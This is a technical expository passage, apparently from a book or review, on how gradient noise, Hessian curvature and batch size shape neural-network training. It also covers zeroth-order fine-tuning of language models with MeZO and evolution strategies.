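The penalty favours parameters at which the examples agree. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of a dataset in which snow appears only behind some of the huskies. Batches with those pictures push the network to associate snow with dogs, and the other batches can move it away from that association.

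The derivation assumes that the learning rate times the number of batches per epoch is small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation. So they tested the penalty directly by training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 1/512, which is too low for the implicit penalty to matter much. Adding the penalty explicitly raised test accuracy. The best coefficient was 1/64, the same as the best learning rate for ordinary SGD, as the formula predicts.

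In another experiment, they took 16 small steps on each batch instead of one large step. To first order, this leaves the noise unchanged but makes the penalty 16 times weaker. The best test accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.8%. If SGD's noise were what improved generalisation, the two versions should have performed about equally well.

### Full-batch training on CIFAR-10

If small batches help because of better optimisation and this penalty, training without gradient noise should be able to give the same benefit. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tried this with a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, computing every gradient from all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

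| Training method | Steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings and number of epochs | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training and a gentler learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping added | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty added and learning rate doubled | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty computed on blocks of 32 images instead of 128 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

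Longer training and clipping closed about 18 of the 20 percentage points between full-batch training and SGD. They also brought the training loss close to SGD's, so most of the original gap came from poor optimisation. The penalty and the higher learning rate closed the rest. Doubling the learning rate without the penalty slightly lowered accuracy. Adding the penalty to SGD, which already applies it implicitly, made no significant difference.

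Simply adding noise to the full-batch gradient did not work. With the original 300 steps, one kind of added noise reduced accuracy to 61.41%, and another raised it only to 79.25%.

These runs still used random crops and flips of the images. To remove that randomness too, Geiping and colleagues created ten altered copies of each image before training and kept them fixed. Full-batch training then reached 95.11% accuracy, against 95.20% for SGD on the same images, so gradient noise was unnecessary on this task. SGD still needed much less compute, because full-batch training took ten times as many passes over the data and computed the penalty separately.

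Full-batch training with poor settings can make noise seem essential. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports test accuracies of 32.71% for full-batch training and 85.52% for SGD, and treats the difference as evidence that noise is critical. But the full-batch network had not fitted its training data well, so the comparison is weak evidence about generalisation. The paper's comparison of batch sizes 32 and 2,048 is better because both runs reached 100% training accuracy. Test accuracy was 2.25 percentage points higher with the smaller batch size.

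### Many passes over the same text

Language-model developers once had little reason to worry about repeated data, but high-quality text is becoming scarce. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes growing interest in training for several epochs, along with evidence that repetition leads to memorisation and overfitting.

Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained models on repeated passes over the same 1 billion tokens and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs for each batch size. Batches of about 64 sequences gave the lowest validation loss for all three model sizes. For the largest model (1.5 billion parameters), the loss was 2.977 with batches of 64 and 3.124 with batches of 512. Late in training, the model trained with batches of 512 had the lower training loss but still the higher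 validation loss, so slow optimisation doesn't explain the difference.

Min thinks the likely reason is that gradient noise acts as a regulariser. When Min added other regularisation, the best batch size for the two smaller models rose from 64 to 128, as expected if noise had been providing some of the regularisation before.

This explanation fits the results for batches of 16 less well. Their gradients are noisier, yet they reached a lower training loss and a higher validation loss than batches of 64. Min attributes this to the larger number of steps, which eventually causes overfitting. One of several attempts to reproduce the small-batch benefit added structured noise to large-batch gradients, but it gave no clear and consistent improvement.

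### One pass over fresh data

The benefit of noise disappears when every batch is new. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) compared batch sizes at equal numbers of steps, so that larger batches were not held back by taking fewer steps. Their models included an image classifier, with a dataset of 5 million synthetic images, and GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters. When they trained on a small subset for many epochs, the noisier runs began behind but eventually overtook the others. With fresh data, the less noisy runs stayed ahead.

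This result alone doesn't show whether noise leads to a different solution or only delays the same one. Vyas and colleagues call the second possibility the golden path, meaning that noisy training follows roughly the route that exact gradients would take, with some loss of progress. On a parabola, each step is linear in the noise, so the average position over many runs matches the noiseless run exactly, and the scatter around it only adds to the expected loss.

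One experiment reduced the gradient noise partway through training by increasing the batch size. After 2,880 steps, 60% of the way through, GPT-2-small's batch went from 64 sequences to 512, while the learning rate stayed the same. The loss dropped sharply, then followed nearly the same curve as a run that had used 512 from the start, shifted in time. Reducing the batch size partway through made the loss rise immediately.

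Two models with the same loss can still make different predictions, so Vyas and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the models assigned to test examples. Soon after the switch, the formerly noisy model was at least as close to a low-noise model as two low-noise models with different random starts were to each other. This is strong evidence that noise had not led the model to a different kind of solution, at least for these models and batch sizes. The sudden drop in loss would make sense if noise had kept the parameters up on the sides of a valley while they moved along it.

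The result concerns progress per step. For a given number of examples, smaller batches still did better because they allowed more updates. Some regularisation can also still help when the data is fresh. In one of the single-pass image experiments, a small amount of weight decay lowered the test loss, although gradient noise did not.

### Does noise explain Adam's advantage?

If noise mostly slows single-pass training, Adam may outperform SGD on language models because it is less affected by noise. Researchers had observed that gradient errors have heavier tails in language models than in image models, and that Adam's advantage is also larger in language models.

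Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, tested this explanation by increasing the batch size up to the whole dataset. They tuned the learning rate for each batch size on two image tasks and three language tasks. On the language tasks, removing the noise did not reduce Adam's advantage over SGD in training loss, and generally increased it. Beyond a certain batch size, larger batches hardly improved SGD's progress per step but continued to improve Adam's.

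Sign steps with momentum closed most of the gap with Adam in full-batch training but did poorly with small batches. This fits the earlier examples in which noise gave individual gradient entries the wrong sign. Adam's advantage therefore seems to come largely from how it rescales the gradient. These runs used constant learning rates, and the full-batch ones took relatively few steps, so the results may apply more to early training than to a complete run.

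In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) found that carefully tuned SGD with momentum performed similarly to Adam when training transformers on small batches. Adam's advantage was therefore smallest where the gradients were noisiest, the opposite of what the noise explanation predicts. They also found it hard to explain this dependence on batch size directly with existing accounts based on rare words or uneven curvature.

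## Steep and flat directions: where the noise goes

When Vyas and colleagues reduced the gradient noise partway through training, the loss fell at once, as if noise had been holding the parameters up on the sides of a valley. Whether neural networks have such valleys depends on the Hessian. Each eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction in parameter space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. The spectrum, or full set of eigenvalues, shows how many directions are steep (highly curved) and how many are nearly flat.

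### The spectrum of a trained network

Levent Sagun and colleagues found in 2016 and 2017 that the Hessian eigenvalues of classifiers split into a few large positive ones and a bulk near zero. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found roughly as many large eigenvalues as classes. In a ten-class example from *Hessian Surgery* (2026), eight eigenvalues lay between 20.5 and 828.6 and the median of the bulk was 0.0134, so the steepest direction was about 62,000 times as curved as a typical one.

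*Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) traces the clusters and outliers among the Hessian's eigenvalues to a hidden symmetry. Suitable changes to the network or its data make many eigenvalues exactly zero or exactly equal. Undoing those changes breaks the symmetry and produces the observed clusters and outliers.

Language models have many more steep directions. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) studied a model with 150 million parameters, not counting its input and output layers. Its Hessian is too large to store, but a program can multiply it by a vector without storing it. With 1,200 such products, the researchers could resolve eigenvalues about 1.5 million times smaller than the largest. The spectrum often had a group of large eigenvalues, mostly in the output layer, about as numerous as the 8,192 tokens in the vocabulary.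 Below them was a long tail where curvature was roughly inversely proportional to rank, so the millionth direction was about ten times as curved as the ten-millionth. This tail comes from the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that has no negative eigenvalues.

The full Hessian has negative eigenvalues, so the loss surface is only approximately a valley. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) found very large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model, although the estimate is coarse because it uses only ten Hessian-vector products.

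### A valley with two directions

Take the loss ½(100x² + 0.01y²), which has curvature 100 along x and 0.01 along y. Start at x = 0 and y = 100, where the slope along y is 1. Let the noise have a standard deviation of 10 in each direction, and set the learning rate to 0.001.

Along x, each step removes 10% of the displacement and adds a random kick of about 0.01. The two effects balance at a typical distance of 0.023 from the minimum. Along y, each step removes only 0.001% of the displacement, so the kicks add up as √T over T steps, as in the earlier hundred-step example. The effect of the slope grows faster, almost in proportion to T, until y has covered much of the distance to the minimum.

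| Steps | Movement along y due to the slope | Typical movement along y due to noise | Typical distance from the minimum along x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.023 |
| 10,000 | 9.5 | 0.95 | 0.023 |
| 100,000 | 63 | 2.1 | 0.023 |

After 10,000 steps, following the slope has reduced the loss from 50 to about 41. The random movement along y adds only 0.005 to the expected loss. The bouncing along x adds 0.026, although it is typically about forty times smaller than the movement along y.

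Flatness mostly delays the increase in loss that noise causes. With equal noise in every direction and a small learning rate, noise eventually adds about the same amount to the loss in each direction, whatever the curvature. The steep direction reaches that amount within a few dozen steps, but the flat one takes hundreds of thousands, and a training run may end long before then.

The steep direction also limits the speed along the flat one. Any learning rate above 0.02 makes x diverge, even with exact gradients. At 0.02, y still takes about 5,000 steps to cover 63% of the distance to its minimum.

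### Where the gradient points and where learning happens

The exact gradient is also misleading in this example. Early in the run, it typically has a component of about 2.3 along x and 1 along y, so about 84% of its squared length lies along x, where movement yields no lasting progress.

Gur-Ari and colleagues found an even stronger concentration in real networks. They trained classifiers on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 with SGD, then computed the gradient and Hessian over the entire training set. With ten classes, the share of the gradient's squared length in the ten steepest directions was small at first but soon rose to nearly 1. The subspace spanned by those ten directions changed little after the first hundred steps or so, while the next ten directions kept changing.

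They suggested that learning may happen mostly in this tiny subspace. If the subspace contains nearly all of the gradient, a step confined to it should lower the loss about as much as a full step, based on the slope alone. This estimate leaves out the curvature term, which is largest in these directions.

*On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss* (Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues, 2018) had already suggested the opposite that same year. The researchers trained a small image network, then restricted its updates to the single steepest direction, which raised the loss. When they instead removed that direction from every update, the loss reached a level similar to ordinary SGD's, but in a region with higher curvature.

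Song, Ahn and Yun tested the suggestion directly in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (2025). They trained three networks with SGD: a fully connected one on 5,000 handwritten digits, a convolutional one on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a transformer on 1,000 sentences labelled by sentiment. Once the part of the gradient in the steep subspace was about 95% as long as the whole gradient, they continued training in two versions, one keeping only the part of each update inside the steep subspace and the other only the part outside it. They recomputed the subspace at every step.

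Updates inside the steep subspace stopped lowering the loss, while updates outside it worked as well as ordinary SGD, even though they discarded most of each gradient. The convolutional network's training accuracy was only about 53% at the switch, so this did not happen because training was nearly finished.

Song and colleagues then switched from SGD to full-batch gradients with the same small learning rate. The gradient almost immediately left the steep subspace, and it returned when they switched back to SGD. Noise had therefore kept the gradient in that subspace by repeatedly pushing the parameters off the valley floor. With large learning rates, exact gradients also pointed mostly in steep directions, because the steps overshot the floor. In that case too, only the flat directions were needed to lower the loss.

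Momentum and Adam favour the flat directions. Song and colleagues measured how far each optimiser moved relative to the gradient in the steep and flat parts separately. These are averages over the first 1,000 full-batch steps of the sentiment transformer:

| Optimiser | Effective learning rate, steep directions | Effective learning rate, flat directions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.010 | 0.010 |
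| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.007 | 0.083 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.033 | 0.467 |
| Adam with momentum | 0.0004 | 2.664 |

The loss fell faster for optimisers with a higher effective learning rate in the flat directions. Momentum raises this rate by accumulating the weak slope along flat directions, while it averages out the oscillations along steep ones.

Later experiments also found that the steep and flat directions play different roles, but they show that the steep directions still matter. *BSFA* (2025) scaled the steep and flat parts of each update separately and found that the steep part mainly affected stability, while the flat part mainly affected speed. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), networks trained only in the flat directions from the start often matched or beat SGD, but they frequently diverged at larger learning rates.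 Without updates in the steep directions, nothing brings the parameters back to the valley floor when it shifts.

*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) reports that training inside the "bulk" fails. This is compatible with the previous result because "bulk" there refers to directions in which a small change to the initial parameters comes through training almost unchanged, not to directions of low curvature.

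### When steep steps stop helping

Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, work out when this happens on a quadratic loss with normally distributed noise. Let λ be the curvature in a direction, c the distance from the minimum along it and κ² the noise variance. If the updates use only some of the directions, the expected loss falls exactly when the learning rate is below

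2 Σλ²c² / (Σλ³c² + Σλκ²)

where the sums run over the directions in use. The numerator comes from the slope and the denominator from curvature, including the curvature penalty on noise.

In the two-direction example, when x is at its typical distance of 0.023 from its minimum, the learning-rate limit for steps along x is 0.001. This equals the learning rate in use, so these steps leave the loss unchanged on average. When x is closer to its minimum, they raise the expected loss. The limit for steps along y is about 2, so those steps still lower the expected loss. Updates restricted to the steep subspace can therefore fail to lower the loss even when that subspace contains most of the gradient.

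Deng and colleagues also derive a critical learning rate above which the steep share of the gradient rises on average, unless it is already very close to 1, and below which it falls. If training starts far from the valley floor with a suitable constant learning rate, the share first falls as the parameters descend the steep sides. Later, noise keeps the parameters from settling on the floor, and the share levels off at a high value. In simulations with 500 dimensions, 50 of them steep, this level approached 1 as the gap between the steep and flat curvatures grew.

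The analysis matches what Song and colleagues saw, but it includes no neural-network experiments. It also applies less well very close to the minimum, where the slope along the flat directions nearly vanishes and noisy steps along them can raise the loss too.

### Progress hidden along the valley floor

If noise keeps the parameters above the valley floor, the measured loss understates how far they have travelled along the valley. Suppose the two-direction example had a thousand directions like x. The bouncing would add about 26 to the loss, nearly three times the reduction from 10,000 steps along y. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth would remove about 24 of this within a few hundred steps, but y would move ten times more slowly from then on.

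*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to explain a common learning-rate schedule for training language models. The schedule raises the learning rate over a short period, holds it constant for most of the run and then reduces it quickly at the end. The loss looks poor during the constant phase and drops sharply in the final phase, often ending lower than in a run whose learning rate fell gradually throughout.

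They describe the loss as a river valley. The river is a path along which the gradient points in the flattest direction, with steep hillsides on either side. They prove that the expected loss under SGD is approximately the loss at a matching point on the river plus a term proportional to the learning rate. Progress along the river depends on the sum of the learning rates so far. The proof covers only a straight river with no noise along it. Ignoring that noise is reasonable over long runs, because the effect of the slope outgrows the effect of the noise.

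Wen and colleagues tested this picture by training a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and measuring the loss along the straight line between the checkpoints at 20 and 25 billion tokens. With a constant learning rate, the loss dipped between the checkpoints and rose again, as it would between points on opposite sides of a valley. When the learning rate had decayed between the checkpoints, the loss fell smoothly from the first to the second.

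They suggest that the hillsides come from words that are hard to predict. In a toy language, each city has its own distribution of residents' names. At the best parameters, the total curvature of a city's part of the loss is 1 minus the sum of its squared name probabilities. The curvature is near 0 if almost everybody has the same name and 0.9 if ten names are equally common. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned on such sentences showed part of the expected pattern. Lowering the learning rate helped more for cities with varied names (rank correlation 0.39) and slightly worsened the average loss for cities with predictable names.

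If this account is right, a model should also be able to return to a high learning rate after a decay without losing its progress along the river. Wen and colleagues tested this with models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. A single run with decays ending at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens reached losses within 0.006 of those from separate runs, each with a gradual schedule planned for its length. The schedule is therefore useful in practice, though the same prediction could follow from other explanations of the loss curve.

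Meterez and colleagues tested the quadratic assumption more directly. At ten points during training, they replaced the language model's loss with a quadratic approximation and continued training on that. The approximation made 90% of the way through training predicted the fall in the true loss to within 10% for at least another 8% of the run, but the one made 10% of the way through failed almost immediately. The valley calculations above are therefore much more reliable late in training, when the learning rate usually decays, than near the start.

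They also estimated which directions held the remaining loss at the end of training, after allowing for Adam's rescaling. In the Gauss–Newton tail, the loss per direction fell slowly, roughly as the direction's rank to the power of −0.1 to −0.2, so counting twice as many directions would add roughly 80% to the total. The "river" therefore has very many dimensions, whereas in the theorem of Wen and colleagues it has one.

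For a spectrum like this, theory predicts that Polyak–Ruppert averaging works as it does on a parabola, so the excess loss can keep falling as 1/T at a constant learning rate. Averaging can therefore reveal progress along the valley without decaying the learning rate.

Noise also limits how high the learning rate can go during the constant phase. Meterez and colleagues found that, at small and medium batch sizes, raising the learning rate or reducing the batch size could make training on the quadratic approximation diverge. Curvature varies between batches, so a step that is safe for the average curvature can be too long for some batches.

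### How noise lines up with curvature

Measured noise is concentrated in the steep directions, unlike in the examples so far, which put equal noise in every direction. Li, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Hessian based analysis of SGD for Deep Nets*, compared the ten steepest directions with the ten in which gradients from single examples were largest. In fully connected networks trained on ten-class data, the two subspaces soon overlapped almost completely and remained so for the rest of training.

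Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, measured how quickly the noise grows with curvature. Within single layers of small trained networks, the noise variance scaled as a power of the curvature. The exponent was close to 1 for squared-error loss and up to about 1.4 for cross-entropy, the loss that language models use. With an exponent of 1.4, a direction with 100 times the curvature has about 630 times the noise variance.

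They explain this through the Hessians of individual examples. The full Hessian is the average of these matrices, while the noise covariance is approximately proportional to the average of their squares, which gives more weight to highly curved examples. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) derives a power of 1 for a simpler regression model.

Such noise does more harm in steep directions and less in flat ones. In the two-direction example, making the noise variance proportional to curvature while keeping the total the same doubles the loss from bouncing along x to about 0.053. Along y, the noise falls from 10 to 0.14, well below the slope of 1, so practically every step moves y the right way, even though the estimate's cosine with the exact gradient is still only about 0.23.

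The effect on the critical batch size can be much larger when there are many flat directions. Suppose a network has ten directions with curvature 100 and a million with curvature 0.01, and the curvature along the gradient is 1. The ratio of the curvature-weighted noise scale N′ to the simple one, N, is then the average curvature where the noise lies:

| Noise variance in each direction | N′ / N |
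|---|---|
| Equal | 0.011 |
| Proportional to curvature | 9.1 |
| Proportional to curvature to the power 1.4 | 80 |

All three cases can have the same N, and so the same cosine between estimate and gradient, but their predicted critical batch sizes differ by a factor of about 7,000. This difference could explain why language models benefit from batches far larger than N. It also fits Dang and colleagues' finding that a few hundred steep directions accounted for much of the effect of changing the batch size. The evidence is incomplete, because Zhang and colleagues fitted their power laws to the steepest thousand directions of individual layers, and the power differed from layer to layer. Nobody can yet determine N′ for a large language model from its spectrum alone.

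## Fine-tuning language models by random perturbation

Some methods estimate the gradient by trying random changes to the weights instead of using backpropagation. The noise in these estimates is easier to describe than the noise from random batches, because its variance is almost the same in every direction, but there is far more of it. With billions of parameters, the cosine between such an estimate and the true gradient is below 0.0001. Researchers have nevertheless used these methods to fine-tune language models, which means training them further on a particular task after their general training on text.

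### Estimating a gradient from two losses

The two-point estimate uses only values of the loss:

1. Draw a random vector z with one entry per parameter, each with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Measure the loss on a batch after adding εz to the parameters, where ε is a small number, and again on the same batch after subtracting εz instead.
3. Divide the difference between the two losses by 2ε, which gives the slope along z.
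4. Multiply z by this slope and use the result as the gradient estimate.

For small ε, the estimate is (z · g) z. Suppose there are two parameters, the true gradient g is (3, 1), and each entry of z is 1 or −1 at random. If the two entries have the same sign, the estimate is (4, 4). If they have opposite signs, it is (2, −2). Neither points in the direction of g, but their average is (3, 1), so the estimate is unbiased.

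With d parameters, z has a length of about √d, and the estimate's squared length averages about d times that of g. Its cosine with g is typically about 1/√d, the same size as for any random direction. For 13 billion parameters, that is about 0.000009. The two losses determine only the step's length and its sign, which makes the step go downhill. Averaging n estimates raises the squared cosine to about n/d.

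### The classical slowdown

A step along a two-point estimate makes 1/d of the progress of an exact step, by the squared-cosine rule. Theorems for convex problems give the same factor. Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny prove in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* that random-direction methods usually need at most d times as many iterations as gradient methods. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) show in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* that two-point estimates increase the error after T steps by a factor of at most about √d. Since the error falls as 1/√T, reaching the same error takes at most about d times as many steps. They also prove that no method using only two function values per step can do much better in the worst case.

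These results rely on measuring both losses on the same batch, so that most of the batch's noise cancels in the difference. If each measurement has fresh noise, dividing the difference by a small ε magnifies that noise. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) proves that, with fresh noise, the error of any method after T measurements is at least proportional to √(d/T). This holds even for strongly convex functions, where methods that use noisy gradients can reach an error proportional to 1/T. *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Shamir, 2012) shows that the number of noisy measurements needed grows at least as fast as d². *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (2026) gives a lower bound that is nearly quadratic in d for deterministic methods, even when the function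 values are exact.

Lower bounds of this kind show only that some functions are hard. But a slowdown of even a factor of d would rule out fine-tuning a model with 13 billion parameters.

### MeZO

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) introduced MeZO, a method that applies the two-point estimate to all of a model's weights. MeZO saves memory by storing the random seed instead of the perturbation z, which it regenerates when needed. Training therefore takes no more memory than running the model, whereas backpropagation with Adam took up to 12 times as much. On a single 80-gigabyte GPU, MeZO could train a model with 30 billion parameters, while backpropagation could train one with 2.7 billion.

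They tested MeZO on OPT, a family of open language models, with 1,000 training examples per task. These are some of the scores for the 13-billion-parameter model:

| Task | Before fine-tuning | MeZO, all weights | Backpropagation with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 58.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 46.2 | 84.7 | 84.9 |
| ReCoRD (filling gaps in news text) | 81.2 | 81.7 | 74.1 |
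| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 46.9 | 60.1 | 71.1 |
| CB (whether a text implies a claim) | 46.4 | 67.9 | 83.9 |

MeZO came within 1% of backpropagation or beat it on 7 of 11 tasks, counting the best of its three versions. Two of these versions train a small set of added parameters. The third trains all the weights and did as well on 6 of the tasks. With 66 billion parameters, MeZO improved on the original model in 5 of 6 tasks, but Malladi and colleagues did not run backpropagation at that size because of the cost.

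MeZO took 20,000 steps on the 13-billion-parameter model, while backpropagation took 625. But each MeZO step is faster, and with 30 billion parameters the MeZO implementation used half as many processor-hours overall as backpropagation. MeZO also worked only with prompts, which phrase the task as text for the model to continue. A prompt might add "It was" after a film review, so that the model completes the sentence with "great" or "terrible".

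MeZO took 32 times as many steps as the baseline, far fewer than the 13 billion times as many that a slowdown proportional to d would imply. The comparison is rough because the baseline used Adam and a different number of passes over the data. Versions of MeZO with far fewer trainable parameters converged at similar rates, which is better evidence against such a slowdown.

### Total curvature instead of dimension

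The curvature-weighted formula for one step explains how this is possible. Its penalty is proportional to the curvature along the estimate times the estimate's squared length. For a two-point estimate, that curvature averages about tr(H)/d, where tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures in all d directions, and the squared length averages about d|g|². Multiplying the two cancels d. Including a small correction for the part of the estimate along g, the expected change in the loss is approximately

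−η |g|² + ½ η² (|g|² tr(H) + 2gᵀHg)

If every direction has the same curvature L, tr(H) is dL and we get the classical slowdown. In general, let L be the largest curvature and define the effective rank as r = tr(H)/L. The guaranteed progress is then 1/(r + 2) of the progress from an exact step, regardless of the number of parameters. For example, a network with ten directions of curvature 100 and a million of curvature 0.01 has a total curvature of 11,000 and an effective rank of 110. Its steps are slower by a factor of about 112, even though it has about a million parameters.

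Malladi and colleagues prove that, with batch noise and averaging over n perturbations, the slowdown relative to SGD is proportional to r/n when r is much larger than n. They extend this result to a whole run under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, provided that the batch noise shrinks with the excess loss. The classical lower bounds still hold because they cover functions whose curvature is spread over all d directions.

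Malladi and colleagues could not measure r for a large language model. They relied on evidence that trained networks have few steep directions, and assumed that the model had in effect already trained on the task, a condition that prompts help to meet. A long tail of slightly curved directions need not make r large. If each direction's curvature were inversely proportional to its rank, the curvatures of 13 billion directions would add up to only about 24 times the largest. But a group of several thousand steep directions, like the one Meterez and colleagues found, could raise r into the thousands.

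The theorem also assumes that one bound on the Hessian holds throughout a very large region around the current parameters. *Elucidating Subspace Perturbation in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for a much smaller region. It also shows that perturbing a random subset of the weights does not improve the average alignment with the curved directions. Its version of MeZO, which perturbs one block of weights at a time, needed about as many steps as the original but was up to 2.77 times faster on the 13-billion-parameter model because it moved less data through memory.

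### Evolution strategies with 30 perturbations

Evolution strategies try several perturbations before each update. The current model is the parent, and its perturbed copies are the offspring. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used a simple version with n = 30 offspring:

1. Create each offspring by adding σεᵢ to all the parent's weights, where εᵢ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and σ sets the size of the perturbation.
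2. Measure the reward of each offspring on a set of problems.
3. Subtract the average reward from each reward and divide by the standard deviation, which gives a score Zᵢ.
4. Move the parent by (α/n)(Z₁ε₁ + … + Zₙεₙ), where α is the step size.

The parent moves towards offspring that scored above average and away from the others. Earlier researchers had used populations of 10,000 or more on networks with at most a few million parameters.

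The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with two reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO compares several sampled answers to the same question. All methods evaluated the same number of training samples.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | PPO | GRPO (better of two settings) | Evolution strategies |
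|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 11.2% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Evolution strategies used the same settings for every model, while the other methods were tuned for each one. But the size of the advantage may depend on the set-up. In Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, a newer model with 4 billion parameters reached 74.5% on Countdown with GRPO, 75.1% after 100 steps of evolution strategies and 78.6% after 300.

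### When every offspring is worse than its parent

Such small populations may work because good models are common near a pretrained one, so 30 random tries include some improvements. Yulu Gan and Phillip Isola's *Neural Thickets* (2026) describes a broad region of low loss around the pretrained weights in which many directions improve performance on a given task.

In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found that training does not depend on such lucky finds. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown for 500 steps, with σ = 0.001, α = 0.0005 and 30 offspring. At first, a substantial share of the offspring beat the parent. Partway through training, this share fell to about zero, yet the parent kept improving. The same happened with another language model and with a randomly initialised 60,000-parameter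 network trained to recognise handwritten digits.

Their analysis splits each update into a useful part along the gradient of the reward and an irrelevant part perpendicular to it. Let g be that gradient and H the Hessian of the negative reward, so that positive curvature lowers the reward. Let ν be the standard deviation of the measurement noise, which here stands for small, rapid jumps in the reward as the weights change. Then approximately:

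- useful movement: αρ
- irrelevant movement: α √((d − 1)/n)
- expected change in reward: αρ|g| − α² tr(H)/(2n)

where

ρ = σ|g| / √(σ²|g|² + ½σ⁴ tr(H²) + ν²)

Here ρ, which is at most 1, is the correlation between an offspring's reward and the component of its perturbation along the gradient. The denominator is the standard deviation of rewards across offspring, to which the slope, differences in curvature between perturbations, and measurement noise contribute separately.

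Averaging n offspring leaves the useful movement unchanged but divides the irrelevant movement by √n. With 7 billion parameters and 30 offspring, the parent still moves at least 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit of useful movement. The squared cosine is at most 30 in 7 billion, or about 4 billionths. By the squared-cosine rule, all 500 steps together would make about two millionths of the progress of one exact step.

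That rule assumes equal curvature in every direction, but the reward formula depends on tr(H), not directly on d. Irrelevant movement therefore reduces the reward only slightly if most of it is along directions where the reward hardly curves. If the effective rank is 1,000 and ρ is close to 1, the best step size gives about n/r, or 3%, of an exact step's progress.

The offspring do worse than the parent because they move much further from it than the update does. With these settings, each perturbation is about 84 units long, and the update is about 7.6. The drop in performance due to curvature grows with the square of the distance, so it is only 1/120 as large for the update as for an average offspring.

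Suppose the offspring score 12 points below the parent on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and ρ is 0.5. An offspring would have to score six standard deviations above average to match the parent. The update loses 12/120, or 0.1 points, to curvature. It gains αρ|g| along the gradient, which equals (α/σ)ρ² times the standard deviation of the rewards, or 0.25 points. The parent therefore improves by about 0.15 points.

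This is possible because the scores Zᵢ are computed by subtracting the average reward, which removes the loss of reward that all offspring share. In high dimensions, random perturbations have almost the same length and cross many curved directions, so most of the loss due to curvature is shared. The remaining differences in reward still contain information about the gradient.

Smaller perturbations produced some offspring that beat the parent, but training was slower. The differences between offspring due to the slope are hidden by measurement noise when σ is small and by differences in curvature when σ is large. In the model, ρ is highest when these two kinds of noise are equal, at σ⁴ = 2ν²/tr(H²). At this σ, nearly all offspring are worse than the parent if curvature is spread over many directions.

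Dailey and colleagues tested parts of this explanation. They evaluated 300 random directions at several distances from the parent, and the rewards at large and small distances were mostly positively correlated, so bad offspring help identify good directions. In another run, they picked the best of the 30 perturbations and shrank it to the length of a normal update. The parent improved, but less than with the weighted average. When they varied the population size, the improvement per step levelled off at about 30 offspring, although the updates kept getting shorter.

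This levelling off is indirect evidence that the total curvature, tr(H), is low, because further averaging would have kept helping if curvature were substantially slowing progress. The experiments did not measure tr(H). Most of the detailed tests used the same 800 training problems at every step, and the effect was weaker with smaller batches, whose rewards are noisier.

### Drift and forgetting

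The irrelevant movement does not disappear after the update. Each step adds about α²d/n to the squared distance from the starting weights, and successive steps point in nearly unrelated directions, so after T steps the squared distance is about

α²Td/n

Hoy and colleagues tested this on their 4-billion-parameter model. The formula predicts that the squared distance grows by 75.4 per step, and they measured 72.7. After 500 steps it was about 36,000, compared with 1.1 at the end of a GRPO run. The close fit shows that little pulls the weights back in most directions. It is otherwise less informative than it looks, because dividing by the standard deviation fixes the length of each step regardless of the reward surface.

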